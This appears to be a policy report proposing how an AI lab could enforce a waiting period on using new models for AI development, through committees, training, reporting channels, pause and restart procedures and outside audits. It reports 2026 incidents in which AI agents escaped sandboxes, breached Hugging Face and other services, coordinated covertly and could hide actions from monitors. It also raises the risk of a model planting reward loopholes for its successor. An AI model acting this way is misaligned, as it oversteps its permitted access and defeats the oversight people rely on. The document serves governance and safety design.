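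The rule office replies within an hour that the scope rule restricts work on training environments, so she needs an exception. It also asks what the older model can do. She answers that the model found 12 loopholes in a week but evidently misses some, because a colleague then found three more by hand.

When the committee meets, its alignment researcher, who helped build the environment, steps aside for a deputy. The training engineer points out that a corrected environment would also make the next model better at coding. The security engineer doesn't mind if the new model reads the environment but objects to letting it write one, because a misaligned model could leave a loophole that rewards its successor for the same behaviour.

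They approve half the request. For 48 hours, the new model may search a copy of the environment and list the loopholes it finds. A person will confirm each one, and then the researcher and the older model will write the correction. The gateway gives the researcher access to the new model for this project, keeps logging, and ends the access automatically on 6 March. The researcher receives the written reasons by five o'clock, eight hours after she filed the request.

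That same afternoon, the head of pretraining asks to use the new model to write a faster training kernel. The committee refuses within ten minutes because the older model can write one that is nearly as fast and the request has no safety purpose. He can appeal to the directors, but if they take three working days to answer, much of the wait will already be over. An appeal would be more useful if the wait lasted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

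### Two failures that test the design

Anthropic has already had an exemption go badly wrong. The failure lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a software flag that Anthropic intended only for its own staff turned off both logging and the filters against help with biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, the flag also took effect on the platforms where about 50,000 vetted contractors gave feedback on models.

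Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. The model picked out 1,197 suspicious transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, and the company found no clear malicious use. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that other, unknown problems existed.

Eleven months is nearly 24 times as long as a 14-day wait. An automatic end date would have closed a 48-hour exemption on the third day, and a separate log would have recorded the traffic in the meantime. But both protections work only if somebody files a request, and an engineer who sets a flag may not think of it as an exception and so may never ask the committee. The gateway should therefore reject any exemption that lacks a decision number, and the rule office should get a list of all open exemptions every morning.

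The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The committee's default answer of no would help here, since a team gains nothing by filing late. But the default does not protect members from pressure. If the company has already announced a date, everyone on the committee knows the consequences of refusing, and the members who work at the company have to face their colleagues the next day. Giving an outsider a vote would help somewhat. So would a rule against scheduling capability work on the new model for the days before the wait ends, because an exception is harder to refuse when plans already assume it.

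### Evidence from medicine and biology

Universities and hospitals have run committees like this for decades. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people. It has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest may answer questions but not take part in the decision. The institution's officials may stop a study that the board has approved but may not approve one that it has rejected. The limit on the chief executive's power in the design above comes from this rule. Institutional biosafety committees, which review work with engineered genetic material, also need at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

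These committees can be fooled. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a medical device company and a study of a surgical gel, and submitted the study to three commercial review boards. Two rejected it and one approved it. A real company could have gone ahead with that one approval. A lab with one committee can't shop around for approval, but its executives could get much the same result by choosing agreeable members. The lab's board of directors should therefore appoint the members, for fixed terms.

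Review boards plausibly protect research participants, but how much is largely unmeasured. Their delays and inconsistency are well documented. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of American boards and found that the boards differed widely in how long they took and what they decided, even on the same research. There was much less evidence on whether the boards kept participants safe. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that federal agencies work out how to measure the boards' effectiveness.

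A lab could test its own committee using the GAO's method. During each wait, the auditors could file a few invented requests that present capability work as safety research, and tell only the board which ones they are. If the committee approved three out of ten, the board would know that the exemption was letting capability work through, and the written reasons would help the board find out why.

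## How do staff learn the rule and report breaches?

Committees and logs help only if staff can recognise a restricted task and know whom to tell when a colleague breaks the rule. Anthropic appears to have published no training material on its 14-day wait, so the programme below is a proposal. It draws on fields where employees have long had to follow similar rules, though the evidence from those fields is mixed.

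### Who has to know what

Everyone with access to the new model should know its name, the date its wait ends and whom to ask. Beyond that, people need to make the right decisions in their own jobs.

| Group | What they have to decide | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Whether a task is restricted, exempt or doubtful | Treating a training environment as exempt because it makes models more honest |
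| Infrastructure engineers | Which model each automatic service calls | Switching the code reviewer to the newest model the day it is ready |
| Managers | What to promise, and by when | Setting a deadline the team can meet only with the new model |
| Contractors | Which model they may use to write or grade training tasks | Assuming they may use any model they can open |
| Authors of agents' standing instructions | Which model an agent may call, and when it must stop | Writing "use the best available model" |

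Standing instructions are the text that accompanies every task an agent receives. An instruction such as "Use the best available model" may have been harmless for months, but on the first day of a wait it sends every agent that has it to the restricted model. The gateway should refuse those calls, but an agent may then look for another route. Whoever writes the instructions should name the permitted version and tell the agent to stop if a call is refused and report it. Testing the agent on a few sample tasks afterwards is worthwhile, because an instruction that is clear to a person may not produce the right behaviour.

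### A course built on decisions

The course should give staff cases and ask what they would do, starting with the ten tasks in the scope rule, because a researcher writing a grader can't tell from a slogan such as "pace responsibly" whether the work is allowed. Pairs of cases that differ in one fact are especially useful. For example, if the new model summarises its own failures on a dangerous-capability test so that the safety team can review them, the work is exempt. If it turns the same failures into training examples for its successor, the work is restricted, even though the researcher's motive is just as good.

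The lab could then test staff on ten new cases, each with three possible answers: allowed, restricted, or ask first. Someone who guesses would have about a 0.3% chance of getting at least eight right, compared with about 5% if there were only two answers. Including "ask first" also gets people used to asking. The lab should look at which cases people miss, because if half the staff get the same one wrong, the rule is probably unclear.

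Each new model changes which version is off limits, and perhaps which tasks are exempt. With eight new models a year, repeating a 45-minute course for each would take 1,000 employees a total of 6,000 hours, while a five-minute notice with three new cases would take fewer than 700. Staff could take the full course when they join and whenever the rule itself changes, and read the notice for each model before the gateway lets them use it.

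The notice should name a person in the rule office and a deputy for nights and weekends. People are more likely to take a half-formed question to someone they know than to a shared mailbox.

### Does training change conduct?

People learn from courses like this, particularly if they have to practise. *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 quasi-experimental studies of 20,991 workers. Workers learned roughly three times as much from the most engaging methods as from the least engaging ones, such as lectures and videos. Many of the studies did not assign workers to training at random, so some of the difference may come from who took which course.

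*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Training* (Robson et al., 2012) covered 22 randomised trials. It found strong evidence that training improves workers' behaviour, but insufficient evidence that it reduces injury and illness. Similarly, training at a lab could lead staff to follow the procedure more often without preventing faults from reaching the next model.

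Research integrity is closer to a lab's problem, but the evidence on it is weaker. A Cochrane review by Marušić, Wager and colleagues (2016), *Interventions to Prevent Misconduct and Promote Integrity in Research and Publication*, found 31 studies with 9,571 participants, but the studies' quality was too low to show whether training reduces misconduct. Practical exercises on plagiarism looked more promising. In *Rational Ignorance in Education* (2010), Dee and Jacob randomly assigned half of a group of undergraduate courses to require a short plagiarism tutorial, then checked more than 1,200 papers. Students required to take the tutorial plagiarised substantially less. A follow-up survey suggested they had learned what plagiarism was but had not become more afraid of getting caught. However, the participants were students at one selective college, whose careers did not depend on those papers.

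The largest test of how training affects employees' conduct found only a small benefit. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten fake phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Employees randomly assigned to training fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the others. Phishing depends on deception, which a waiting period mostly doesn't involve, so training may work better in a lab. It will probably prevent honest mistakes about what the rule covers, but a lab shouldn't expect it to stop people in a hurry from breaking the rule.

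Reminders inside the tool also have modest effects. Shojania and colleagues (2009) reviewed 28 studies of on-screen prompts for doctors and found that they raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by a median of 4.2 percentage points. Doctors also learn to click past warnings. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A lab should save its reminder for risky moments, such as when someone on an exempt safety project opens a directory of training data. The message should name the older model that can do the job.

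### The pull of the better tool

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is a University of Melbourne survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to public tools. The consultancy KPMG, which sells advice on AI, was a partner in the study, and the answers are self-reports from ordinary workplaces. People tend to understate their own rule-breaking, so the true share could be higher.

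The temptation in a frontier lab may be stronger. Capability researchers know the new model exists and can watch colleagues on safety teams use it. Anyone who believes the twelvefold gain from Anthropic's Slack polls will see two weeks without the model as a large loss, even if using an older model that is 80% as fast would lose them only about two of the ten working days.

Two days can matter a great deal to someone with a deadline, and training won't help if managers reward the opposite of what it teaches. The New York Times reported in 2016 that the American bank Wells Fargo had told employees at an ethics workshop not to open accounts in customers' names without permission. The bank kept its aggressive sales targets, employees kept opening the accounts, and Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 people over five years.

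A lab can avoid making the same mistake. Managers should plan each wait as if the new model did not exist, and should not schedule a launch or a large training run for the day the wait ends. Promotion committees could disregard output from those two weeks, so that nobody is disadvantaged relative to colleagues whose work is exempt. If a team finishes surprisingly early, its manager should find out how before praising the team.

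### Reporting a mistake or a breach

Many breaches will be accidents, and the person who made the mistake will often be the first to know. American pilots have been able to report their own errors to NASA since the 1970s, and the aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty for an inadvertent violation reported within ten days. A lab could offer the same protection for breaches reported within one day, which would leave time to remove the new model's code before anyone trains on it. Deliberate breaches and repeated carelessness would not qualify.

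Reporting someone else, especially a manager, is harder. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff go to a manager, the compliance team or an anonymous Integrity Line. For reports of misconduct, which includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For AI safety concerns, compliance staff consult experts and may refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI does not regard this process as a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadline for it.

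If OpenAI adopted a waiting period, a deliberate breach would count as misconduct, but a dispute over whether a task was exempt would probably count as a safety concern. Even the misconduct deadline is too long for a short waiting period, because someone who reported a breach on day 3 might receive only an acknowledgement until day 33, long after the wait had ended. The rule office should therefore freeze the disputed output on the day of the report and consider blame later.

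Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes three channels: an emergency alert system, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous way to report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the July 2026 version of that policy, Anthropic gives staff a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the responsible scaling officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not the company substantiates them.

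But the anonymous route may not cover breaches of the 14-day wait. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that Anthropic's published procedure covers only breaches of the scaling policy and leaves other misconduct to separate policies. Anthropic announced the wait in November, four months after the July version took effect. Unless the company has since added the wait to the policy, an employee could not be sure that the procedure applied to it.

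In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, xAI answered that its policy was not public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns on the subject, says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy. A lab could easily check this claim by anonymously polling its staff on where they would report a breach.

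### What California law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, protects some of these reports. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, describes two kinds of protection. Employees in California who are responsible for assessing or managing risk may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. Any employee in California may report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself.

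A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. If an engineer has the new model write one training kernel on day 6, the risk is far below that threshold. But a large developer also violates SB 53 if it does not comply with its own published safety framework. If a lab wrote its waiting period into that framework, its Californian employees would therefore have legal protection when they reported a breach. They probably would not have that protection if the waiting period were only a promise in a chief executive's essay.

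LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and brief the board every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation, the burden of proof can shift to the employer. LawAI finds several gaps in the law. It leaves out contractors, although labs often use them for safety testing, and it is unclear how many employees count as responsible for risk. An employee who uses the anonymous channel in good faith but without reasonable cause for their belief has no claim under the new provision if the company identifies and punishes them. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a successful lawsuit could cost far more.

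A lab could close some of these gaps itself by promising contractors the same protection in their contracts and by protecting anyone who reports in good faith.

### When staff do not trust the channel

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied its policy had ever barred such disclosures and published the policy a few months later. According to AIWI, OpenAI and Anthropic had both already dropped restrictive non-disparagement terms, which limit what former staff may say about a company. OpenAI's current policy lets staff go to outside authorities without telling the company first.

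Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. The three warned that the firings were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking up.

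OpenAI replied that all three had repeatedly broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It said it does not fire people for raising concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs, and that security staff found disappearing messages on some of their phones. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks. It is unclear from the public evidence who is right.

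The warning about colleagues is plausible either way, because an employee who cannot see the reason for a dismissal may assume it was retaliation. AIWI also cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, so a promise of protection has to cover the first conversation with a manager. The figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going outside, since most people who report anything probably do so internally first.

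Staff also need to know in advance what they may tell an outside evaluator. Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, according to Hindustan Times. That rule is clear, but it would have excluded one of the fired researchers' main worries, that new architectures could make AI systems harder to understand or control. A lab with such a rule should name someone outside the research chain, such as a non-executive director, to hear concerns about the excluded subjects. Non-executive directors could also review the evidence before the lab dismisses anyone who has recently reported a breach, and make sure the person gets the reasons in writing.

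## How is work paused for review and restarted?

A pause pending review halts specified work until named people have examined it and allowed it to restart. Suppose an employee reports that text from a restricted model has ended up in the training data for its successor. The rule office can freeze the dataset, but a training run may already have used some of it, and agents may be writing more. Someone has to stop the run and the agents, find out what happened and decide when the work may restart.

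No lab appears to have published a procedure for pausing work under a limit on AI-assisted AI development. Labs do prepare for other emergencies. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company detects, investigates and reports critical safety incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed important work five times in 2026.

### Five halts in 2026

| What stopped | Reaction or planned | How long |
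|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Reaction to the model's behaviour | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Mainly a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Probably a reaction to break-ins during tests | Several weeks |
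| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Reaction to a model that reached the internet | 11 days |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Planned | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI withdrew a long-running model because it kept looking for ways around its limits. In one test, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment where it ran code. It then posted its results publicly, following the benchmark's instructions instead of OpenAI's. OpenAI turned such failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. OpenAI restored limited access after testing its new monitor on replays of earlier sessions.

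Clean replays are limited evidence that a failure has been fixed. OpenAI notes that a model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the environment is only a reconstruction. If an unfixed failure recurs in one replay out of five on average, there is an 11% chance that ten replays will all be clean. It takes 14 replays to bring that chance below 5%.

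**The August halt.** Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report, and a pause procedure does little good when detection comes a week late.

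OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload and decided which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. Part of the reason was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

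Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence about whether the largest planned run would be safe. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secured environments first. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Ordinary training could continue under these restrictions.

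On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

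During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company repaired these flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, refers to the pause in the past tense.

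OpenAI judged for itself that it was ready to restart. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may exist. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research that it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened.

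**Anthropic's pretraining delay.** *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes Amodei's explanation of the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then meet. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. This condition for restarting is loose because Anthropic has not said how it will measure progress and will judge it alone.

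### What the halts did not test

None of these halts was meant to limit AI-assisted AI development. The September halt came closest, because for 11 days OpenAI's researchers could not use its most capable models for work that required tools. But they could presumably still use older models for any purpose, so nobody had to separate capability research from safety research. Agents also did much of the testing that allowed training to resume.

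The halts show that a large lab can stop valuable work at short notice and restart it piece by piece. They provide little evidence about whether staff would obey a standing limit, which would apply to every new model, including those that had caused no incident. People accept restrictions more readily just after their own agents have attacked another company. Anthropic's delay did not follow such an incident, but it postponed a run that had not started, so no one had to shut down running jobs. It was also a one-time decision by executives, who can reverse it.

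### The clinical hold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has rules for stopping and restarting trials of new drugs. Its regulation on clinical holds allows it to stop a trial if, for example, the trial exposes people to an unreasonable risk of injury or the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. Unless patients are in immediate danger, FDA staff try to resolve the problem with the company before stopping the trial.

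The director of the responsible FDA division, or someone acting for the director, can impose a hold on a drug trial by telephone. The order identifies the studies it covers and briefly gives the reason, and the FDA must send a written explanation within 30 days. During the hold, the company may not recruit new patients. Patients already in the trial normally stop taking the drug, but the FDA can let them continue if stopping would be more dangerous.

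To restart a trial, the company has to respond to every problem the FDA raised. The agency then has 30 days to lift or maintain the hold and give its reasons. If it misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped. If all of a drug's trials remain on hold for a year or more, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and the company must submit a new plan before it can resume. A lab could copy most of this. It could stop work quickly, specify what the stop covers, give written reasons, set a deadline for the reviewers, and keep work paused if they miss it.

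A clear restart rule can still fail if the cause of the problem is misidentified. In July 2016, the FDA stopped a leukaemia trial by Juno Therapeutics after patients died of brain swelling. Juno blamed a chemotherapy drug that it had added to the treatment and proposed to remove it. The FDA lifted the hold within a week. That November, more patients died of brain swelling even though the drug had been removed, and Juno itself stopped the trial. It abandoned the treatment the following year.

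OpenAI may have had a milder version of this problem. It tightened the isolation of its research environments in August, but a configuration error still gave a model internet access in September. Before the October restart, it searched for unknown flaws, which was a better test than checking that it had fixed the known ones.

### The funding pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, here meaning work that could reasonably be expected to make the viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including one in which staff may have been exposed to live anthrax.

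Agency heads could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause initially affected 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health, and the agency later let about half of them continue, according to *Science*. The projects allowed to continue included work to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test treatments. The pause had therefore initially covered research that the government did not want to stop, and researchers had to argue for exemptions one project at a time.

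The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, but the government set no deadline for adopting one. A federal advisory board delivered its recommendations after 19 months. The Department of Health and Human Services took another 19 months to turn the recommendations into a framework for reviewing risky projects, and the pause ended in December 2017.

It is hard to tell whether the pause made anyone safer. It led to a review process, which sent only a handful of projects to the department's expert panel over the next five years. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found that the framework gave funding agencies no standard for deciding when research was "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous virus. A lab that restricts work "likely" to improve a future model would have the same difficulty deciding which work the restriction covers.

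### Why a pause needs restart criteria

Without criteria for restarting work, the length of a pause depends mainly on who bears the losses it causes. Inside a company, everyone can see the idle chips and the slipping schedule, while the danger is uncertain. The research lead can ask every day whether it is safe to resume. If nobody has specified what has to change, the reviewers have little basis for refusing again, and eventually someone accepts a plausible fix.

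Government officials may be blamed if an experiment they allowed goes wrong, but they rarely suffer if researchers wait another year. A pause can therefore continue because no official wants to end it. The researchers can't do much to end it themselves, since they have no list of problems to fix.

The evidence for this pattern is a few cases and an argument from incentives. No one seems to have counted how pauses with and without criteria end. However, it takes little effort for whoever confirms a pause to write down what would end it and the deadline for the reviewers' answer.

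### Partial pauses

Most halts in 2026 were partial. OpenAI kept smaller runs going in August. During a security drive, it also paused 25% of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems, as Brockman says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The FDA can likewise stop one part of a trial, such as a higher dose, while the rest continues.

A partial pause lets safety work continue, and people are more willing to call one because it is less disruptive. It can also let researchers gather the evidence they need to restart. OpenAI would have struggled to learn whether its largest run would be safe if it had also stopped all its smaller runs.

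The drawback is that permitted work can make up for part of the delay. Suppose a lab postpones a 12-week pretraining run by six weeks. If small experiments during the delay shorten the run by 15%, it takes 1.8 fewer weeks, so the real delay is 4.2 weeks. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller-scale research will offset some, but by no means all, of its delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

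Letting small experiments continue during a partial pause does little harm if the pause is meant to give security engineers time to replace a weak system. If the pause is meant to slow capability growth, the lab has to restrict those experiments too. When a lab orders a partial pause, it should therefore state the pause's purpose as well as what must stop.

### Calling a halt

The rest of this procedure is a proposal based on the halts above and the FDA's rules. The new model from the earlier examples is restricted from 1 to 15 March. On 6 March, an approved safety project starts using it to write synthetic data. Because of a wrong setting, the data goes into a folder that feeds the successor's training run. At 2 a.m. on 9 March, the scheduler alerts the engineer on call that the project's daily use has jumped from 200 chip-hours to 5,000.

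The lab should already have a list of events that require a halt, so that she doesn't have to decide in the middle of the night whether this one is serious enough. It could contain:

- Output from a restricted model in a training dataset, a grader or another restricted destination.
- A restricted model that is running outside the gateway.
- A failure of the logs or monitors that cover a restricted model.
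- A specific, credible report from an employee that any of these has happened.

A jump in chip use gives the engineer a reason to look, although it isn't on the list. She finds the data in the folder and calls a halt. She shouldn't need anyone's permission, and no research manager should be able to reverse her decision. The head of the rule office then has 24 hours to confirm the halt or end it. The lab should not penalise an engineer for a false alarm raised in good faith, because wasting a few hours is much less harmful than contaminating a model.

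OpenAI's August rules offer a useful default, which is to pause when in doubt. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Up to an hour could pass before anything stops, which is as long as the long-running model took to find a weakness in its sandbox. Software should cut the agent's network access as soon as the alert goes out, while people decide whether to pause its other activity.

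The halt order can be a few lines long. It lists the models, projects, clusters and datasets that must stop, the work that may continue, and the reason. The first version should be broad, which in this case means covering the safety project, the successor's training run and any other job that has read the folder. Reviewers can release a job in the morning if the records show that it never used the data.

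### Stopping jobs and agents safely

A training run is fairly easy to stop. The software saves a checkpoint and releases the chips, and the register marks the checkpoint as suspect so nobody uses it by mistake.

Agents are harder, because they may be halfway through changing something and may have started other agents. The engineer should work in this order:

1. Block new tasks and new agents.
2. Withdraw the agents' passwords, keys and network access, so that they can't affect other systems.
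3. Freeze the agents and copy their memory and files.
4. Use the gateway's records to find any agents they started, and do the same to those.
5. Shut them all down, then have a person finish or undo any half-made change.

None of these steps should depend on an agent's agreement. The lab should also freeze any channel through which agents can warn or instruct each other, like the message board shared by the hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Security monitors, logs and systems that people need for their safety should keep running throughout.

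Besides the frozen copies, investigators will need the gateway and scheduler logs, the dataset with its labels, the agents' standing instructions, the changed setting and the relevant staff messages. The lab should suspend automatic deletion for all of these and store a copy that the affected teams can read but not alter.

### Review and restart

The rule office leads the investigation, with a training engineer from an unaffected project. Within two working days, they should be able to say how the data reached the folder, where else it went and why the repository's checks did not reject it. The exceptions committee then sets the restart conditions. For this case, they might be:

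- The investigators can reproduce the error and explain it.
- Someone who did not write the repair has tested it, and has looked for other settings that could cause the same failure.
- The successor's training run goes back to the last checkpoint from before 6 March.
- The logs and monitors have passed a test with a deliberately planted violation.
- The team has deleted or locked away every copy of the data.

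Under the third condition, the lab loses three days of training. Removing the data and continuing from 9 March would avoid this loss, but no one can reliably remove what the successor has already learned from it. Going back also removes any advantage the lab gained from the breach, which matters if the next breach is deliberate.

The waiting period should get longer too. If the safety project loses access to the new model from 9 to 12 March, the restriction should end on 18 March. Otherwise, capability researchers would get the model on schedule while safety researchers lost three of their 14 days with it.

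Three people sign the restart order: the head of the rule office, the committee's security engineer and its outside member. The head of pretraining confirms that the team can meet the conditions, but cannot authorise the restart. The chief executive may extend the pause but not shorten it. Work then restarts in stages, first the safety project, then a small training run, then the full one. A reviewer watches each stage for a day before the next begins.

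Once the committee has complete evidence, it should answer within two working days and give its reasons in writing. If it answers late, the work stays stopped, as under a clinical hold, but the matter also goes to the non-executive directors. If the pause reaches 30 days, the board must either set new conditions and a new review date or cancel the work.

A lab should practise pausing and restarting work before it has to do so for real. Twice a year, the auditors could plant a harmless dataset in a restricted folder without warning the staff on call. They would time how long it takes someone to notice and how long it then takes for the last agent to stop. They could also ask the head of research to press for an early restart and see whether anyone signs off on it.

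## How can outsiders check compliance?

A lab that broke its waiting period could still produce logs showing that it waited, because its own staff run the systems that make the logs and choose which ones to hand over. Records convince a rival or a regulator only if they would have looked different had the lab cheated, so someone outside the lab has to check them against evidence the lab doesn't control.

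Even an honest lab can give outsiders incomplete records. A misplaced setting turned off logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms for eleven months, so the company could have handed over its records without knowing what was missing.

### What an outsider would need to see

The new model from the earlier examples finishes training on 1 March, and its wait runs until 15 March. An outsider would have to check several claims to confirm that the lab waited.

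| The lab's claim | Evidence to request | A test the outsider can run |
|---|---|---|
| Training ended on 1 March | The scheduler's record of the run, and a fingerprint of the finished model | Compare that fingerprint with the model in use on 15 March |
| No capability team used the model | Gateway logs, and logs from the machines that ran it | Try to reach the model from a capability team's account |
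| The compute accounts are right | Job records, a chip inventory and electricity bills | Pick jobs at random and read what they ran |
| Exceptions were few and justified | Every request, with the votes and reasons | Follow each exception into the logs |
| Staff kept to the rule | Private interviews | Choose the people, and ask what they used and why |

The fingerprint works like the ones that protect the logs. A lab in a hurry has a reason to claim that training ended earlier than it did. If the lab gives an outsider the fingerprint on 1 March, and the fingerprint matches the model that researchers open on 15 March, then that model existed by 1 March and nobody has trained it since. The match does not rule out an earlier usable copy, so the outsider also needs the record of the whole run.

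Exception records should include refused requests, because a team that asked for the new model and didn't get it is a sensible place to look for a breach.

The outsider also has to read enough sessions to find breaches. In the earlier illustration, approved safety projects ran 5,000 sessions a day, of which 80 broke the rule. An auditor who read 50 sessions at random would have a 45% chance of finding no breach. Reading 186 would cut that chance to 5%. At ten minutes each, that would take 31 hours. These figures assume the auditor recognises a breach on sight, which is optimistic for safety research.

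Interviews can uncover breaches that leave no trace in the logs, such as a researcher reading the new model's advice and typing the code by hand. If one researcher in twenty knows of a breach and would admit it in private, interviewing fifteen researchers chosen at random would have a 54% chance of reaching at least one of them. If the lab chooses the fifteen, it can leave those people out.

### METR's team at Anthropic

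An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a lab. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, under which evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Amodei called admitting them the key step for verifying any promise to pace development.

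Outside testers used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Release tests could also come too late to catch a lab breaking a waiting period, since the lab could finish its next model before any test began.

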